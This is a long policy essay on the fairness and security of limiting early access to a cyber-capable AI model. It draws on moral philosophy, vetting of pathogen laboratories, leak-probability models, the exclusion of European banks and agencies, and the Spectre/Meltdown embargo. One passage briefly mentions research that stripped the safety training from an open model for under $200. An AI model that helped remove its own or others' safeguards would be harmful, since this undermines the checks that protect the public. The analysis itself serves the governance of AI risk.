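Asking everyone for consent would not work any better. Hansson points out that if everyone can veto the risks that others impose on them, the result is a stalemate. With a model capable of hacking, this happens even if the developer does nothing, because one person could object to wide access, another to narrow access, and a third to a delay that leaves flaws unrepaired.

Some philosophers therefore ask what people could reasonably reject instead of what they have agreed to. Under *contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's theory, an action is right if it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints and do not add them up. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between killing Bob and letting ten million people feel slight discomfort. On this view, killing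 Bob is wrong because none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as strong as his, and their number doesn't matter.

How to compare complaints is less clear when nobody knows who will suffer. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends an *ex ante* view, which judges complaints by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. The rival *ex post* view judges them by the outcomes we should expect, so if someone will almost certainly die, that person's complaint counts in full even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

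Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains Frick's argument through the choice of a vaccine for a million children who would otherwise die of a virus. One vaccine saves them all but leaves every child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the paralysing vaccine has an expected value of 8 for each child, and the risky one 9.99. On the ex ante view we should choose the risky vaccine, since we can truthfully tell every family that it was the better bet for their child. On the ex post view we should choose the paralysing one, because dying is a much greater burden than living with a paralysed leg.

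By Frick's argument, a developer could defend early access if it improved everyone's prospects. It may well do so for many people, because repairs could lower their risk by more than possible leaks raise it. But it worsens the prospects of people who rely on software that no member repairs, because they bear the risk of leaks without the benefit of repairs.

Rüger also objects that the ex ante view gives too much weight to ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You can let him kill the one in the weakest box, or let him permanently but mildly injure the other 25, reducing each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weakest box. Letting the villain kill that person then gives each hostage an expected well-being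 of about 9.62, compared with 9.52 for the injuries. So on the ex ante view you should let that person die, even though the only difference is that you can't see who it is.

A developer could take advantage of this by never finding out which hospitals run software that nobody repairs, and then describing early access as a good bet for the average patient. Frick partly anticipates the problem. According to Rüger, if finding out who will suffer would be very expensive, Frick allows an official to proceed without knowing. This seems to imply that the official should find out when it is cheap, and surveying hospitals about their software would cost a developer very little compared with building the model.

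#### Compensation

Endörfer's main example has the same structure as the last row of the table. Jeb is an Amish farmer who doesn't fly but lives under a flight path. He is one of ten million people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so we should expect about ten injuries. On the ex ante view, Jeb's tiny risk does not outweigh the passengers' benefit from flying. On the ex post view, someone will foreseeably suffer a severe injury, and that person can reasonably reject air travel unless victims get enough compensation.

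Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for an injury. The airlines could pay that sum to each victim, or they could pay each of the ten million people $0.50 in advance. The expected value per person is the same, so $1 in advance would be worth more. Endörfer argues that on the ex ante view Jeb would therefore have no reason to reject the dollar in favour of compensation after an injury. But it would be callous to tell him after he has lost an arm that we owe him nothing more. One reply is that most people dislike risk and would rather be compensated if they are injured. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment would overcome this preference, and anyone who later lost an arm would still get nothing more.

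Endörfer seems right about what we owe Jeb. By the same reasoning, a developer that offered every hospital a free security scan would still owe something to a hospital's patients if a thief later used its model to attack that hospital. But it would be hard to identify those patients. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the leukaemia rate among 1,000 people from 1.0% to 1.5%. About 15 people get the disease, five of them because of the chemical, but nobody can tell which five. Hospitals suffered cyberattacks long before Mythos, and it may be impossible to prove which later attacks depended on a leaked login. An insurance fund could pay the victims of every serious attack, whatever tool the attacker used, but developers would then pay for many attacks they had nothing to do with.

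Money also can't repair every harm. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to risk causing more reparable harm than anyone could realistically repair. A company might be able to restore one hospital's records, but not those of a thousand hospitals in the same week, and no company can compensate a patient who dies. On this view, the risk of a very large harm counts against early access even when the harm is unlikely and the developer has promised to pay.

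#### Combining the criteria

None of these conditions is enough by itself. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) doubts that we can avoid adding up gains and losses across people. She argues that freedom to act conflicts with freedom from expected harm, so any workable rule must sometimes let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. A developer that refused to consider how many people are affected would struggle to choose between repairing software with a thousand users and software with a billion.

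*Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (Van de Poel, 2025) lists nine criteria from the literature, including net benefit, informed consent, Hansson's rule and the possibility of repair or compensation. Another, *non-domination*, requires that those who impose a risk not hold arbitrary power over the safe options of those who bear it. The formula leaves this out. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion and offers no formal appeal. Published rules and an outside reviewer would reduce that arbitrary power even if the risk of a leak stayed the same.

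Van de Poel argues against giving each criterion a weight and choosing the option with the best average score, because the underlying theories have no common scale and the public would get a number instead of reasons. He would have decision-makers look for a judgement that fits their principles and the facts of the case, and treat their moral uncertainty as one more consideration. This is less precise than a formula, but a developer could explain the result to someone who bears the risk.

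### How sharp is the contrast?

Vaccines benefit more people than the clinic example suggests. Jamrozik, Handfield and Selgelid (2016), in *Victims, vectors and villains*, point out that vaccinated people also protect infants and people with weak immune systems who can't safely or effectively have the vaccine. Vaccines therefore have a G(S) of their own, and ranking people one by one can fail for vaccines too, since a dose may do less for someone whose whole household has already had one. But these effects on others are nearly all good. A careless person who gets vaccinated still helps to protect the neighbours, so an official with plenty of doses doesn't need to ask whether the recipient is trustworthy.

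Antibiotics are much closer to AI access. A course of antibiotics can save the patient who takes it, but it also favors resistant bacteria, which can later infect people who never took the drug. A hospital may therefore keep its most important antibiotics for infections that other drugs can't treat, and require a specialist to approve each use, even when it has plenty in stock. As with the hacking model, there is no fixed K, and the harm falls partly on outsiders, who may be in other countries.

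Antibiotic resistance differs from the misuse of a hacking model mainly in speed and intention. Resistance usually builds up over many courses of treatment, and hardly anyone takes antibiotics to cause it, so a hospital can focus on how much of the drug it uses and for which infections. A single thief who stole access to a hacking model could deliberately do great harm in a week, so a developer also has to look closely at who the user is and how well they protect their login.

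Doctors give reserved antibiotics to patients who will probably die without them and for whom nothing else works, not to whoever seems most responsible. Need can therefore still justify a hazardous use, provided that no safer alternative will do. This suggests that an AI developer should ask whether a hospital needs to use the model directly or whether a scanning service would find the same flaws.

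When computing power is short, a developer faces both problems at once. Let cᵢ be the hours of computing that organisation i would use and C the hours available. The developer must still maximise U(S) + G(S) − p(S) × H, but now the total of cᵢ for the admitted organisations can't exceed C. Admitting a bank then increases the danger and also prevents the next-best applicant from using those hours. More chips would relieve the shortage of hours but wouldn't reduce the extra danger.

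A developer should turn down applicants whose risk exceeds their benefit, even if this leaves some hours unused, because the shortage is not the only limit on access. It should then ration the available hours among the rest. A simple pass mark for safety would make this easier to run, but the developer would then treat an applicant that barely passed as no more dangerous than one with excellent security.

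Individually, these differences are of degree. Vaccines have public benefits, antibiotics endanger outsiders, and computing hours run out. A hacking-capable model is unusual in its combination of features: one hostile recipient could quickly do large and correlated harm to people everywhere, while a good recipient could protect those same people. The largest practical change is that refusing everyone becomes a serious option, as it already is for a last-resort antibiotic on a given day.

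### Which fairness principles survive

The principle of producing the greatest total benefit still applies, but the allocator has to subtract the expected harm to outsiders and ignore business that one company merely takes from another. Instrumental value matters more than it does for most medical treatments, because much of the benefit comes from what recipients do for others. But it should count only if the recipient can keep its access secure. A maintainer of essential software that can't protect its login might do more harm than good, and in that case someone else should run the model on its code.

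A lottery is still fair between applicants that carry similar risks and would provide similar protection, but a weighted lottery works badly for managing danger. If a developer thinks an applicant would probably misuse the model, giving it a 10% chance of admission instead of 50% reduces the expected harm but still leaves a one-in-ten chance of handing the tool to the wrong organisation. A low weight makes sense for a patient with a weak claim to a medicine, because that patient harms nobody by winning, but an applicant whose risk exceeds its benefit should be excluded from the lottery.

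First come, first served is a poor rule for sharing any scarce good, and when the good is dangerous it also puts pressure on the developer to vet applicants quickly. Reciprocity, or rewarding past contributions, is a weak reason to give anyone a dangerous tool. But a long record of reporting flaws responsibly is evidence of how an applicant will behave, so the developer can consider it when estimating risk, without treating access as a reward.

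The principle of giving priority to the worst off changes the most. With a vaccine, helping the worst off usually means giving them a dose. But a small hospital with poor security may be both among the worst off and among the most likely to let a login leak, so giving it full access could endanger its own patients as well as everyone else's. Its patients have a claim to protection, which a developer can meet by having a more secure organisation examine the hospital's software and help repair it. The developer should judge its choice of partners partly by how many such hospitals end up safer, rather than by how many have a login.

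## How can applicants be ranked by risk?

A developer that promises to admit applicants "in order of risk" could start with those most exposed to harm or those least likely to cause it. A small hospital with old software and one technician is easy to attack and bad at keeping its login secure, so it would rank near the top by exposure and near the bottom by safety.

If a developer ranks applicants only by their exposure to attack, it will give logins to the people least able to protect them. Ranking only by how safely applicants would handle access will keep favouring organisations that already defend themselves well. A large bank that criminals attack every day and that employs hundreds of security staff ranks high on both measures, so the decision to admit it is easy.

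### Importance and maturity

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tries to take account of both kinds of risk. Its subject is differential access, the practice of favouring defenders over likely attackers. IAPS thinks developers usually ask how someone could misuse a hacking capability and forget to ask which defenders could safely adopt it. It describes three approaches:

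| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk models, such as those no better than existing open ones | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight |
| Manage access | Medium-risk models | Everyone gets a basic version, and trusted defenders get more | Slow and complicated to run |
| Deny by default | Models that could give ordinary criminals the skills of a state | A few carefully chosen defenders | Everyone else may fall behind attackers |

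To choose an approach, a developer scores the model's skill in each area of hacking from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state), on a scale from Britain's AI Security Institute. The highest of these becomes the model's overall score. If a model analyses malware at an apprentice's level (2) but breaks into networks as well as a moderately resourced state (5), the developer should treat it as a 5.

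IAPS then sorts applicants by *criticality* (how much of society depends on them) and *maturity* (how well they can secure and use the tool). Microsoft and Amazon Web Services score high on both, which makes them "keystone defenders". Energy, water and transport operators are often critical but immature. Independent security researchers are usually less critical, but IAPS calls them "force multipliers" because their discoveries help others. Critical organisations come first, whether mature or not, and force multipliers come second. Force multipliers would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous, because there are so many of them to supervise.

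This order can conflict with another recommendation, that nobody should get advanced capabilities without meeting a minimum standard of security and competence. A power company could be a top priority and still fail the standard. Many grid control systems are decades old and cut off from other networks, and their operators rarely employ AI specialists. IAPS therefore favours giving access to the companies that monitor these systems, test them with simulated attacks or make their equipment. One monitoring company can protect hundreds of customers. For the most dangerous models, IAPS suggests that an operator such as a government could keep the model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences.

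Relying on a few such companies is risky because a breach at one can spread to its customers. Attackers who inserted malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds breached 18,000 organisations, by IAPS's count. A monitoring company that protects hundreds of utilities therefore needs much better security than any single utility.

The utilities may not need the most dangerous capabilities. IAPS examines five cyberattacks or campaigns against infrastructure between 2015 and 2021, and finds that bad configuration was the only or main problem in all of them. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the attackers got in through a remote login that didn't require a second proof of identity. An AI system that looks for unprotected logins could prevent such an attack without being able to write an exploit. Five chosen cases can't show how common bad configuration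 is as a cause, but if it is common, the hospital's technician may gain most from a tool that would be of little use to a thief.

Denying access is also risky. Attackers may steal a restricted model, build their own or use an open one that is almost as good. They would then have a capability that most defenders have never used, which IAPS calls an "offensive overhang". So rejecting a water company because of its weak security doesn't necessarily make anyone safer.

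### Ranking the system before the applicant

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* ranks AI systems instead of applicants. To place a system in one of its three tiers, from educational to frontier, an assessor asks about four things:

- capability, especially in tests of dangerous skills
- autonomy, from answering single prompts (0) to acquiring resources or changing its own deployment (4)
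- the stakes of the field it works in, such as defence or financial markets
- its declared use and how safe it has proved

The system goes into the highest tier that any of the four indicates. A developer can't get a powerful hacking model into the educational tier by calling it a tutor or showing that it has low autonomy. Like IAPS's rule that the highest skill score counts, this avoids using an average, which would let harmless features hide a dangerous one.

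The proposal also states its principle as a formula. If X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone, anonymously), then

**X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)**

where B is the broadest access allowed. B falls as capability (C), autonomy (A) or the stakes of the field (D) rise, and it increases with demonstrated safety (S). A system that passes the safety tests for its tier gets the broadest access the tier permits. One that hasn't passed them gets the narrowest, or moves up a tier until its developer supplies the evidence. The formula gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so two assessors could agree on all of it and still disagree about whether 50 or 5,000 organisations should have a model.

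S measures the safety of the system, not of the people who use it, so the formula alone would give a well-guarded bank and our small hospital the same limit. A developer therefore also needs something like IAPS's sorting of applicants. The proposal is stronger on who should decide, because a company that earns more from wider access has a reason to underrate its own model's dangers. It would have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, define the tiers and check the developer's evidence, whereas IAPS mostly leaves the choice to developers.

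### What dangerous pathogens can teach about vetting

In May 1995 a man in Ohio with ties to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of microbes. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) recounts that the supplier told him he needed an established laboratory to open an account. He faxed false information on a forged letterhead, and the supplier approved him and shipped the vials. The supplier became suspicious only when he phoned to complain that they were late and described his planned experiments. Officials recovered the vials unopened from his car. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud because no law prohibited him from obtaining plague.

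Congress passed a law the next year, and from 1997 laboratories had to register if they sent or received the most dangerous pathogens, but not if they only kept existing stock. When someone posted anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that had the bacterium, and the list it got was probably incomplete. New laws in 2001 and 2002 made laboratories register the pathogens they possessed and barred certain people from access. A developer could leave a similar gap if it recorded which companies had logins but not which contractors used them.

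The Federal Select Agent Program now runs this system. Its checks correspond quite closely to those that *Asymmetry by Design* proposes for AI:

| Step | Proposed for AI access | Pathogen laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Check the organisation's legal status and the background of named staff | The FBI checks the records of every individual |
| Purpose | Applicant describes the intended use | Laboratory must confirm that each person has a legitimate need |
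| Security capacity | Check internal controls; require hardware security keys, or secure rooms for the riskiest models | Safeguards must match the danger of the pathogen |
| Logging | Record use and look for unusual activity | Laboratories need approval for transfers and must report thefts, losses and releases |
| Review | Renew approval regularly, or end it when the task is finished | Officials inspect laboratories and renew individuals' approvals |
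| Revocation | Withdraw access after misuse | Officials can suspend or revoke registration |

The Ohio case shows that an identity check is weak if it relies on documents from the applicant. A developer should contact the organisation through an address the developer has found independently. An applicant can also lie about its purpose, but the statement is still useful because whoever reads the logs can later compare them with it. If a company that applied for access to repair a web browser starts examining the controls of a power station, the developer can ask why.

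An independent body could carry out these checks instead of the developer. IAPS suggests this might work better when an applicant competes with the developer, since the developer could otherwise use security as an excuse to exclude a rival.

#### The programme's record

At the end of 2024 the pathogen programme had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved individuals. During the year it approved access 4,210 times and barred 18 people, or one for every 234 approvals. Seven of the 18 were barred for being in the United States unlawfully, the most common reason. So few refusals could mean that the rules deter dangerous people from applying or that the check catches very few of them, and we can't tell from these figures which is true.

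Officials carried out 196 inspections that year and referred 14 matters to the FBI, but they didn't suspend or revoke any registrations. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. Eight of the losses turned out to be record-keeping problems, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth. Laboratories also filed 273 reports of releases, a category that includes exposing a worker to a pathogen. None of these caused illness or spread, but there was more than one report per organisation on average, so small failures are common even in laboratories that officials inspect. An AI developer that hears of no failures from its partners should probably question its reporting system before concluding that they are safe.

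The programme says that since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died and no member of the public has fallen ill because of work in a registered laboratory. This is a good record, but attacks with the pathogens it covers were already rare, so it is hard to know how many the programme prevented. Morse also doubts that the rules would stop a trained microbiologist from isolating many of these organisms from nature.

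The rules' drawbacks are equally hard to measure. The scientists Casadevall and Relman argued that the rules might hinder research on treatments and so leave society more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics. Morse notes that the number of papers per million dollars of research funding fell after 2002, but regulation alone can't explain the fall. A later presidential order, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, acknowledged that differing rules and poor coordination between agencies could make compliance costly enough to discourage legitimate work. The order also called for a separate top tier for the pathogens most open to deliberate misuse.

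In 2012 the programme had more than 400 registered facilities and over 13,000 approved people. If the counts are comparable, many laboratories have since left. That leaves fewer places from which a pathogen can escape, but some of those laboratories may have been doing useful research.

### How quickly the chance of a leak grows

Mythos Preview may have reached the wrong people on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access that day. They reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic was investigating possible access through one of its outside vendors and had found no sign of a breach beyond the vendor's systems.

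David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen, because thousands of people probably had access through the participating companies. He also thought each addition to the group made a leak more likely. We can estimate by how much if we assume a rate. Let q be the chance that any one partner lets access escape in a given month, n the number of partners and t the number of months. If the partners' failures are independent, the chance that none of them lets access escape is (1 − q)ⁿᵗ, so the chance of at least one escape is

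**P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵗ**

Suppose, for illustration, that each partner's monthly chance of a leak, q, is 0.2%, or about 0.6% over three months. The chance of at least one leak in those three months, P, is 1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰, or about 26%, with 50 partners. With 200 partners it is 1 − 0.998⁶⁰⁰, or about 70%, so the group will probably have a leak even though each partner is very careful.

#### When failures come together

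Partners don't always fail independently. They may all log in through the same cloud service, for example, so that one breach exposes everyone. If we keep each partner's monthly risk at about 0.2% but change how much of it comes from a shared system, the chance of at least one escape in three months changes a lot:

| Source of each partner's risk | 50 partners | 200 partners |
|---|---|---|
| All from its own weaknesses | 26% | 70% |
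| Half from a shared system | 14% | 45% |
| All from a shared system | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Sharing an entrance makes a leak less likely but larger. In the last row, either everyone's access leaks at once or nobody's does. If one stolen login is enough to do most of the damage, a single well-guarded entrance is better than 50 separate ones. But if 50 stolen logins would do 50 times the damage of one, the expected harm is the same in every row.

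A shared weakness can also add to the risk from the partners' own weaknesses. The Mythos report concerned a vendor that Anthropic would have had whether it had five partners or 500. If a vendor has a 1% monthly chance of a breach, the three-month risk rises only from 26% to 28% with 50 partners, but nearly doubles from 3% to 6% with five. A developer that admits very few organisations should therefore worry at least as much about its own suppliers as about its partners.

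#### When another partner is worth the risk

Suppose again that any escape of access leads to serious misuse, which does 1,000 units of harm. The 51st partner raises the three-month chance of an escape by 0.44 percentage points, so it needs to provide more than 4.4 units of benefit to itself and others. The 201st raises it by only 0.18 points, because one of the other 200 would probably let access escape anyway, so it needs to provide more than 1.8 units.

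On these numbers, a newcomer who brings 3 units of benefit isn't worth adding to a group of 50, but 150 such newcomers are worth adding together, because they bring 450 units of benefit and about 440 of expected harm. A developer should therefore either keep its group small or make it much larger. But this argument works only if a second escape does no further damage. If the developer notices each escape and shuts it off within days, each one does its own harm, and every newcomer adds about 6 units of expected harm, however many came before. A developer shouldn't use the likelihood of an earlier escape as an excuse to stop checking applicants.

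Differences between partners matter more than the size of the group. Suppose our hospital has a 5% monthly chance of losing its login. Adding it to the 50 partners raises the three-month risk by nearly 11 percentage points, as much as adding 26 ordinary partners would. The hospital would have to provide more than 100 units of benefit to justify having its own login instead of a scanning service.

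### People and governments that pass the checks

Vetting an organisation reveals little about the individuals who will use the system. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, an online forum post, recommends a few months of early access for a standard group of organisations. In the discussion of the post, one critic objects that a trusted organisation may betray the developer and a trusted employee may betray both. The author replies that a few dozen organisations are much easier to monitor than the whole public, and that governments have long used security clearances to deal with the same problem.

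The critic answers that a clearance involves a far more invasive investigation of each person than anyone proposes for AI, and that clearances matter less than limiting how many people know each secret. The anthrax letters suggest that even individual checks have limits. The FBI concluded in 2010 that the sender was a scientist who worked with anthrax at a US Army laboratory, though he had died before any trial. A search for criminal convictions would not obviously have identified him.

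Limiting the number of users per organisation seems the more promising response. If leaks come mainly from individuals, a developer could admit 100 organisations with 20 users each at about the same risk as 50 with 40 each. Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users in its higher tiers make sense for this reason, even if the exact numbers are debatable.

Stricter checks can also deter legitimate applicants. The critic points out that attackers specialise in getting past restrictions, while defenders have other work to do and may give up on a long application. A volunteer who maintains open-source software in the evenings might not spend an evening documenting a security policy. So an AI developer should look at how many legitimate applicants abandon the process as well as how many suspicious ones it rejects.

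Governments are harder to rank. The critic notes that some public bodies and private firms break into computers as part of their work, and that many of them would pass the vetting while their targets would not. *Asymmetry by Design* lists the NSA as an example of a keystone defender, although the agency also spies. IAPS suggests that developers assess the likelihood of misuse by checking past incidents, audits, certificates and references. An intelligence agency could do very well on all of these and still plan to use the model for attack.

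A developer could admit only the part of an agency that does defensive work and require it to report any flaws it finds to the software's makers. These conditions would help if the agency used the model on the developer's servers, where the developer could see the logs. If the agency used it on a classified network, the developer would mostly have to trust the agency to comply. A company is also poorly placed to punish its own government for breaking the terms.

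### How long can a restriction help?

Vetting loses much of its purpose once anyone can download a comparable model. An open model's safeguards may not last long, since MAIAM cites research in which a team removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Mowshowitz expected open models to match Mythos within a year or so. Defenders have until open models catch up to find flaws, repair them and get people to install the repairs.

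Suppose an open model is four months behind the early-access model, and a partner finds a flaw on its first day of access. Repair may take the usual 90 days, which leaves about a month to install the update. A hospital that needs six months to install it will still be vulnerable when the open model arrives. If the open model is a year behind, the same hospital has three months to spare. Flaws that partners find later leave less time in both cases.

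Leaks may end the partners' exclusive access before an open model does. If each partner has a 0.2% monthly risk of a leak, a group of 200 will more likely than not have had one by the end of the second month, and a group of 50 by the end of the seventh. If an open model is four months away, the larger group will probably lose its exclusive access through a leak, and the smaller group through the open model. However, a developer can close a leak once it knows about it, but nobody can recall an open model.

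General tests of AI ability are an imperfect guide to the delay. IAPS describes research by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which extra software let existing models carry out complex attacks that they couldn't manage before. An open model that looks several months behind on general tests might already be good enough for an attacker with the right tools. It could also do well on tests but fail against a real network that people are monitoring.

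MAIAM accepts that model files leak and that some developers will publish theirs anyway, so it claims only that restrictions make the spread of frontier models rarer and harder. That can still help defenders a lot if they use the extra time. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* suggests measuring how long organisations need to secure their systems after each new model, and releasing a model quickly if it doesn't cause another surge in reported flaws. A developer could also vet applicants faster as open models catch up. If a comparable open model is two months away, a water company that waits two months for approval gets no head start.

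## What happens to those left out, and what are they owed?

Suppose a Spanish bank asked for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Anthropic turned it down. The bank would miss the chance to use the model to find flaws in its own software. It might also be more exposed to attack, for instance if a criminal stole a partner's login. And JPMorganChase, which had access, might get a head start and win some of the Spanish bank's customers.

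If a bank left out of early access only misses a benefit, it is no worse off than if Anthropic had admitted nobody, so it can complain only that the selection was unfair. If other organizations' early access makes the bank easier to attack, the bank and its customers are worse off than before, and Anthropic owes them some protection. Giving some companies a head start over their competitors mostly moves money between companies. That matters less to the public, but it is hard to justify when the developer defended the restriction as a way to protect everyone.

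### Which losses have happened?

| Group | Documented | Only predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Small hospitals, banks and utilities | Few had access to the first programmes | More break-ins than at larger organisations |
| Open-source maintainers | More reports than some can handle | Attacks on flaws they haven't repaired |
| Competing firms | Smaller cloud companies fell behind in 2018 | Contracts lost to firms with Mythos |
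| Independent researchers | They can't check most of the claimed findings | Fewer discoveries outside the programmes |
| Organisations outside the US | Refusals, delays and suspended access | More attacks and lost business |
| The public | No measured harm | Stolen data and interrupted services |

Open-source maintainers have the best-documented problem, and it comes as much from the flaws the model finds as from lack of access. On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 flaws reported to open-source projects, of which maintainers had repaired 97 (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it listed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 known repairs (Anthropic, 2026). The share repaired had doubled to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair had tripled to nearly 4,500. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, the details of a flaw can become public after 90 days even if nobody has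 fixed it. If a volunteer maintainer can't keep up, their users may then be easier to attack than before.

Independent researchers' main loss is the ability to check Anthropic's claims. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that withholding the details was "a big problem". In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, examined the records Anthropic had released. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that fewer than 10% of 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's detailed list showed 202 repairs, while its dashboard showed 421. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades of severity, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how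 much the programme has protected them.

### Banks and governments in Europe

On 21 April three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic would soon give European banks access to Mythos, and one of them expected it within days. CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* also reported that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have the model, partly to keep competition even.

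Five weeks later, eurozone banks still had no access to Mythos, according to The Irish Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* (2026). The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises about 111 of the largest, called them to a meeting on 26 May. Frank Elderson, a senior ECB supervisor, called their lack of access "unfortunate" but no excuse for inaction. He hoped that the American banks at the meeting, some of which had used Mythos, would share what they had learned. In July the ECB told banks to close AI-related security gaps by 31 October, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks* (2026). The order also covered the European units of JPMorganChase and three other American banks, so banks with and without early access faced the same deadline.

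Access was also uneven among governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos early, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, but The Next Web reported in June that no European Union institution could see the flaws Mythos had found in systems that European banks and governments used every day. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament had called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. Anthropic agreed at the end of that month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

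*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept the Preview after the US export directive of 12 June. It describes ENISA as "cut off", but Anthropic had apparently only promised ENISA access by then, so earlier reports that it was already using the model seem to have been premature. On 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced the Preview, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Techzine reports that ENISA still didn't have the newer Mythos 5.1.

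ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, which The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts with the long wait for Mythos. This contrast is slightly too favorable to OpenAI. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that the EU had spent months seeking access to OpenAI's models and got it in July, so the two sides already had an agreement when Astra arrived.

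ENISA's work with OpenAI gives some idea of the benefits the wait may have delayed. The work uncovered four flaws in the code of an EU project, all of which developers have since fixed. The most serious could have let an attacker take over someone's account by reusing an old recovery link to reset the password. An agency without such a model might have left those flaws in place for longer. That would be a missed benefit, but nobody has shown that an attacker used the flaws. The case also suggests that a second supplier can reduce the loss when the first refuses access.

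Having a second American supplier doesn't protect foreign customers if the US government blocks exports by both. Vincent Strubel, who heads France's cybersecurity agency, told Clubic that French certification rules protect cloud customers against some risks, such as a foreign "kill switch", but can't guarantee access to the technology itself. He wants national or European alternatives without aiming for self-sufficiency.

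### Do security restrictions serve trade interests?

A restriction justified by security can also help a country's own companies. If American banks can repair their systems months before German banks can, they may have fewer failures and lower costs. An essay in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, argues that most of the recent trade restrictions imposed in the name of security were really mercantilism, which means using trade policy to enrich one's own country at the expense of others. But it says it may be too soon to assume the same about AI.

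The main reason given is that China was reportedly considering limits on exports of its best models. China had used cheap models to extend its economic influence, so giving this up would suggest real security fears. The limits might also suggest that Chinese officials wanted to keep a commercial advantage at home, especially since they were considering restrictions on who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

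The US directive doesn't look much like ordinary protectionism, because it stopped an American company from selling its product abroad and led the company to suspend American customers as well. But American companies' interests differ, since Anthropic wants foreign customers while an American bank with Mythos gains if its foreign rivals can't have it.

Comparing foreign applicants with equally good security could help separate the motives. If officials approved a German hospital, which competes with hardly any American company, but refused a German bank, trade would be a plausible explanation. If they refused both until each improved its security, the official explanation would be more convincing. Outsiders can't make this comparison without a count of refusals by country and industry.

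### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

The technology industry faced a similar choice in 2017, when researchers at Google and several universities independently discovered flaws in most modern processors. The flaws, called Spectre and Meltdown, let a program read data in a computer's memory that it shouldn't have access to, including passwords. They were especially dangerous in cloud computing, where unrelated customers share a server.

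Google's security team, Project Zero, usually gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. SecurityWeek reported that it agreed to a much longer embargo this time because the fixes were complicated. The main companies began hearing about the flaws in June 2017 and planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed that Microsoft and Linux developers were preparing unusual fixes, and the companies moved the announcement up to 3 January.

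The chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm worked together on the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon had early warning. Digital Trends reports that Intel also told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Rob Joyce, the White House's top cybersecurity official, said the National Security Agency had been unaware of the flaws. Senator John Thune said only IBM had reported contacting the US government before the announcement, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018). Nobody told the CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded group that helps companies coordinate repairs.

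The embargo did protect many people. Microsoft, Google and Amazon defended their cloud customers before the details became public, as The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) explains. But Joyent, a smaller cloud company, had to catch up. Another, DigitalOcean, told its customers that the embargo had limited its ability to understand the danger, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*. The smaller companies had less time to prepare, which left their customers more exposed once the flaws were public and gave anyone choosing a cloud provider that week a good reason to prefer Amazon.

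Art Manion of CERT/CC described other problems to the Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018). Patches stopped some computers from starting, and one for older versions of Windows accidentally let any user take complete control of the machine. He blames the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, too little time to prepare. But he doesn't report any attack on an organisation left out of the embargo, and he calls the process "reasonably successful" overall.

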